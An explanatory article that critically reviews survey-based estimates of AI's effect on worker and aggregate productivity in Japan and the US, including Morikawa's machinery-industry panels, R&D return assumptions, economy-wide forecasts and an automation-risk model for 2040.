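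The closest match to Morikawa's method is an American survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. At first they assumed, without asking respondents, that generative AI made people 25% more productive in the hours they used it. This was the median of five earlier studies, and from it they estimated an aggregate effect of 0.125–0.875%. Morikawa noted that his respondents' average of 25.9% was almost identical, although his question covered all kinds of AI.

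In November 2024, three economists asked American users of generative AI how many more hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without it. This measures the gain on the whole job directly, so it does not depend on how people interpret "share of tasks". Their paper for the St. Louis Fed, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), reports that users saved 5.4% of their working hours, very close to Morikawa's 5.6%. Across all workers the saving was 1.4%, compared with his 0.50% when he weighted by hours, mainly because more than a fifth of American workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week.

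The economists used a standard model of production to convert the 1.4% into a productivity gain of 1.1%. They later revised the 2024 results because they had changed the order of the questions, which can affect the answers. An update based on surveys from early 2025 put the saving at 1.6% of hours and the productivity gain at 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. In the most recent data, from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving rose from 1.6% of hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later.

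The share of work time that American workers reported saving thus rose by about half a percentage point over that year. In the same four quarters, US TFP grew by only 0.07% after adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*. Other influences on productivity could have hidden a gain of that size, but the official figures do not yet confirm what workers report.

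## Following the same workers, and the forecasts drawn from them

Morikawa surveyed the same people again in October 2024, which let him separate workers who had just started using AI from those who already used it the year before. The 237 continuing users reported an average worker-level productivity effect of 7.9%, compared with 4.4% for the 451 new users. Continuing users used AI for a larger share of their tasks (17.8%, compared with 13.7%) and reported a larger efficiency gain in those tasks (30.2%, compared with 23.6%).

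Morikawa interpreted the gap as a sign of diminishing returns. He thought AI had spread first to jobs where it helped a lot and was then spreading to jobs where it helped less, so later users would add less to productivity than earlier ones.

Morikawa's figures also fit a more hopeful explanation, that the new users simply had less practice. According to a footnote in the paper, the continuing users had reported an efficiency gain of only 22.9% in 2023, slightly less than new users reported in 2024. Morikawa did not ask about task shares in 2023, so the same comparison is impossible for the full productivity effect.

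About 440 panel members said in 2023 that they used AI at work, but about 200 of them no longer said so in 2024. Those who stopped had reported smaller gains than those who continued. Many of the new users would presumably stop too, so comparing all new users with only those who continued from 2023 exaggerates the difference.

### Machinery workers a year later

Morikawa surveyed the same 1,609 machinery workers in November 2024 and November 2025, asking about both task share and efficiency each time. The share of workers using AI rose from 14.4% to 34.2%. Across the two surveys, 12.3% of workers used AI both times, 21.9% started and 2.5% stopped. Use was highest among makers of information and communications equipment (59.3%) and lowest among makers of general-purpose and production machinery (26.0%).

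| Average among users | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Continuing, 2024 | Continuing, 2025 | New, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task share | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency gain | 21.0% | 18.8% | 21.1% | 25.6% | 14.9% |
| Worker-level effect | 4.6% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

Morikawa now sees two mechanisms. People whose tasks suit AI best start using it first, which he calls selection. With experience, users apply it to more tasks or get more out of it, which he calls learning. Selection is essentially the argument he made in 2024. Learning works against selection, because new users' small gains should grow.

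The evidence for selection is fairly good. New users in 2025 reported an average productivity gain of 1.9%, compared with the 5.3% that continuing users had reported a year earlier. When Morikawa controlled for age, education, pay and other characteristics, the 2025 gap between new and continuing users narrowed only from 4.1 to 3.4 points. People who gave up AI had averaged 1.7% while they used it. But some continuing users may have had years of practice by November 2024, so part of their lead could come from earlier learning.

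Learning is harder to judge. Continuing users' task share and efficiency gain both rose by more than four points, which is probably too much to be due to chance. But their average productivity effect rose by only 0.7 points, and the effects varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points in 2024 and 8.9 in 2025. With that much variation and probably only about 200 continuing users, the margin of error on the change is likely to be a point or more, so the true improvement could be zero.

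Most users gained very little in either year. The median productivity effect was 1.0% in both surveys, and in 2025 more than three-quarters of users used AI for at most 10% of their tasks.

The average effect among users fell from 4.6% to 3.4% because so many beginners joined. But the effect on the whole industry rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, because even beginners gained something, and non-users gain nothing. New users added about 0.42 points (21.9% of workers × 1.9%), and improvement among continuing users added about 0.09 (12.3% × 0.7 points). Workers who stopped using AI subtracted about 0.04. Morikawa likewise attributes more than 80% of the increase to the larger number of users.

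These figures also depend on very few young workers. Only 14 people in the panel were in their twenties, according to the first version of the study, which Morikawa published in December 2025. After weighting, they represent 15.5% of the industry's workforce.

### What machinery workers use AI for

Research and development (R&D) was the most common use in 2025, chosen by 40.4% of AI users. Marketing (19.5%), production management (19.0%) and human resources (13.9%) followed. In the December 2025 version, Morikawa wrote that nobody chose marketing or human resources, so he presumably corrected a tabulation error later. R&D came first in both versions.

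In the same survey, 78.1% of AI users said they used language applications, such as those for writing documents or translating.

Most machinery workers surveyed wanted their workplace to use more AI and robots. Of all respondents, 12.8% wanted a significant increase, 68.7% wanted an increase and 18.5% wanted no increase. About 90% of AI users were in favour. Support was also stronger among people who said their workplace was short of staff, and 73% of all respondents reported at least a slight shortage.

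Morikawa concludes that few of these workers worry about losing their jobs to AI, but his question doesn't fully support that conclusion. A worker can want help with an understaffed production line and still fear for their own job, and in his October 2024 survey AI users were more afraid of job loss than other workers were. Two of the question's three possible answers also favoured expansion.

### The forecast for the machinery industry

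Morikawa expects AI to raise labour productivity in the machinery industry by 0.3–0.4 percentage points a year over the next several years. He adds a contribution from future users to one from existing users:

future users: 18.5% of workers × 1.9% to 3.4% ÷ 5 years = 0.07 to 0.12 points a year

existing users: 34.2% of workers × 0.7 points a year = about 0.25 points a year

The 18.5% are people who expected to start using AI within five years. The lower figure applies if they gain as much as new users did in 2025, and the higher figure applies if they gain as much as the average user. Morikawa regards the higher figure as an upper limit.

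Most of the forecast comes from existing users, and that part is also the weakest. The 0.7-point improvement was among people who used AI in both years, 12.3% of the workforce, but the formula applies it to all 34.2% who used AI in 2025. If only the original group kept improving, it would add 0.09 points a year and the total would be about 0.2. Newer users may learn as quickly, or faster because they start from so little, but Morikawa has not yet observed them for a second year. He also extrapolates in a straight line from two surveys, which he acknowledges is a mechanical calculation.

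The forecast number of future users, by contrast, looks too low. It adds 18.5% of workers over five years, or 3.7% a year, but 21.9% had started in the past year. A further 19.8% said they would start more than five years from now, and some of them will probably start sooner. If as many people started in the next year as in the last, and each became 1.9% more productive, they would add 0.4 percentage points to overall productivity that year.

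The two problems bias the forecast in opposite directions, so 0.3–0.4 could turn out about right, but for reasons other than Morikawa's. That would roughly match the past year, when the industry-wide effect rose by 0.4 points.

### If AI makes research more productive

Morikawa makes a separate calculation for R&D, because better research could be worth far more than the researchers' saved hours.

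Morikawa uses a standard approximation that R&D's contribution to annual productivity growth equals R&D spending as a share of output multiplied by its rate of return. Machinery firms spend about 20% of their value added on R&D, and he assumes a return of 30%, somewhat below the 36% average of earlier studies. If AI raised that return by a fifth, from 30% to 36%, productivity growth would increase by 1.2 percentage points a year (0.20 × 6 points).

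In December 2025, Morikawa assumed that AI would raise the return by a tenth, which gave a gain of 0.6 points. By July 2026 he had doubled the assumption without citing new evidence on returns. The resulting gain is three or four times the one he forecasts from saved labour, but the survey contains no measure of research output.

A fifth is close to the efficiency gain that users report, but only for the tasks they do with AI. If research as a whole became 3.4% more productive, in line with the average user's gain, and its return rose in proportion, the same formula would give 0.2 points. A single discovery could add much more than that.

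### The whole economy in April 2026

In his April 2026 column, Morikawa extended the forecast to all of Japan. He estimated that AI raises its users' productivity by 6% on average and puts labour productivity more than 1% above what it would be without AI.

The numbers match those in slides Morikawa presented in February. Alongside the machinery panel, he had surveyed a new sample of 5,680 workers from all industries in November 2025. The slides show that 22.3% of them used AI, for 15.9% of their tasks on average and with an efficiency gain of 24.4%. The mean worker-level effect was 6.2%, which gives 1.4% for the economy, but the median effect was only 1.5%. He cites a 2026 JSPMI paper, *人工知能・ロボットと労働環境*, as the full account.

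Morikawa expects AI use to raise labour productivity by about 0.3% a year over the next several years, yet he puts the increase in Japan's productivity growth at only 0.2 points. The figures fit together because AI was already contributing to growth:

| Component | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Future gains from AI use at work | 0.3 |
| Less gains already included in recent growth | −0.2 |
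| Additional growth from AI use at work | 0.1 |
| Additional growth from more productive R&D | 0.1 |
| Total additional growth | 0.2 |

Since Japan's productivity has been growing by less than 0.5% a year, another 0.2 points would be a substantial improvement.

The R&D effect is much smaller than in machinery because Japan spends only about 3.5% of GDP on R&D. The column does not show the calculation, but a return 3 points higher, as in the December 2025 version of the machinery study, would give the 0.1 figure.

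The 0.2 points already included in recent growth are more doubtful. Morikawa offers the figure tentatively in the slides, and it amounts to spreading the 1.4% over seven years. But his survey estimates of the aggregate effect rose much faster, from 0.46% in October 2024 to 1.4% in November 2025. The 2024 sample had lost many young workers, who use AI most, but that can explain only part of the difference.

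If the increase was real, a future gain of 0.3% a year would be a sharp slowdown. AI alone would also have recently added about twice as much as Japan's total productivity growth, while other factors together reduced productivity. More likely, workers' reports overstate how much extra output AI has produced so far.

Other Japanese forecasts are higher. In August 2026 the Daiwa Institute of Research estimated that generative AI would add 0.5 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years (*AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*). The figure rises to 0.9 points with "physical AI", which does manual work through robots and other machines, and to 1.5 points if use spreads faster. Morikawa's estimate of 0.3 points covers a shorter period and is based on what workers reported in 2025.

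### A model of Japan in 2040

In another RIETI project, Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino (2025) model how AI and robots could replace human work by 2040. Their paper, *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure*, considers what machines may be able to do and when companies would find it worth paying for. RIETI used the results in a projection of Japan's industries that it built with METI.

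The model divides each occupation into activities, such as reading, writing or moving the hands quickly. In autumn 2024, 13 experts estimated what skill level AI and robots could reach in 2024, 2030 and 2040. They had to assume a company of about 500 employees that could install the technology within a year and save more than it cost. The researchers compared those levels with what each occupation requires:

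automation risk index = sum of (required skill level × *d*) ÷ sum of required skill levels

Here *d* is close to 1 for skills where the technology clearly exceeds the required level, and close to 0 for those where it clearly falls short. An index of 0.5 therefore means that machines could do about half of the job, with more demanding skills given more weight.

Fukao (深尾, 2025) gave the scores in a December 2025 talk, *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*:

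| Occupation | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packers | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| General clerks | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Truck drivers | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Managers | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| IT systems consultants and designers | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Researchers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Companies in the model choose whichever method is cheaper for each activity. The researchers assume that the prices of AI and robot equipment and services fall by 7.5% a year while wages rise by 0.94%. Since both methods use some labour, the cost of the automated method falls by 4.87% a year relative to the human one.

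They also assume that adoption takes eight years after a technology starts to pay for itself, because laws, suppliers, skills and company organisation have to catch up. A workplace with 500–999 employees would adopt in 2038 what the experts expect to be worthwhile in 2030. Workplaces with 1,000 or more employees would adopt it in 2034, and those with 100–199 in 2049.

Workplace size strongly affects the results. Automation comes much later in elderly care than in medicine, although the main occupations in the two industries have similar scores. About 51% of medical workers work at sites with at least 100 people, compared with 15% of care workers. Fukao and colleagues note that care homes could catch up if suppliers developed cheap services for small sites.

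The order of occupations is almost the reverse of what Morikawa found. Researchers have one of the lowest scores in the model, but R&D is the leading use of AI in his surveys. Information services score 0.13 and road transport 0.42 for 2024, while in Morikawa's survey that year information and communications workers were six times as likely as transport workers to use AI. The model measures whether machines could take over an activity, including physical work, while Morikawa measures whether people use AI to help them. This is the main reason for the difference, since AI can help researchers a lot even if it could not do their job alone.

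The model calculates the share of the cost of each industry's work that goes to AI and robots in 2040, so it also provides no direct check on Morikawa's growth forecast. The authors had little data for some inputs, including how spending on AI and robots divides between labour, equipment and services.

### AI agents

Neither forecast accounts for how quickly AI agents, which carry out work with little supervision, improved in 2026. Morikawa's latest data are from November 2025, and the 13 experts gave their estimates a year earlier. In a May 2026 lecture, the University of Tokyo economist Noriyuki Yanagawa said that agents could now automate office work. He added that society still has to decide how far to use what is technically possible, which is one reason to expect a delay. But eight years may be too long for software that companies can add to computers their staff already use.

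Agents also make Morikawa's questions harder to answer. If an agent cuts a five-hour task to one hour of checking, the worker is 400% more efficient at it, but answers to the survey are capped at 100%. If the agent does the whole task, the worker may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of the task share.

The long-run effect would remain uncertain even if the answers were accurate. Morikawa warns of the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its prices tend to fall, so its share of spending may not increase. Economic growth then depends increasingly on work that AI cannot do, or that customers prefer a person to do.
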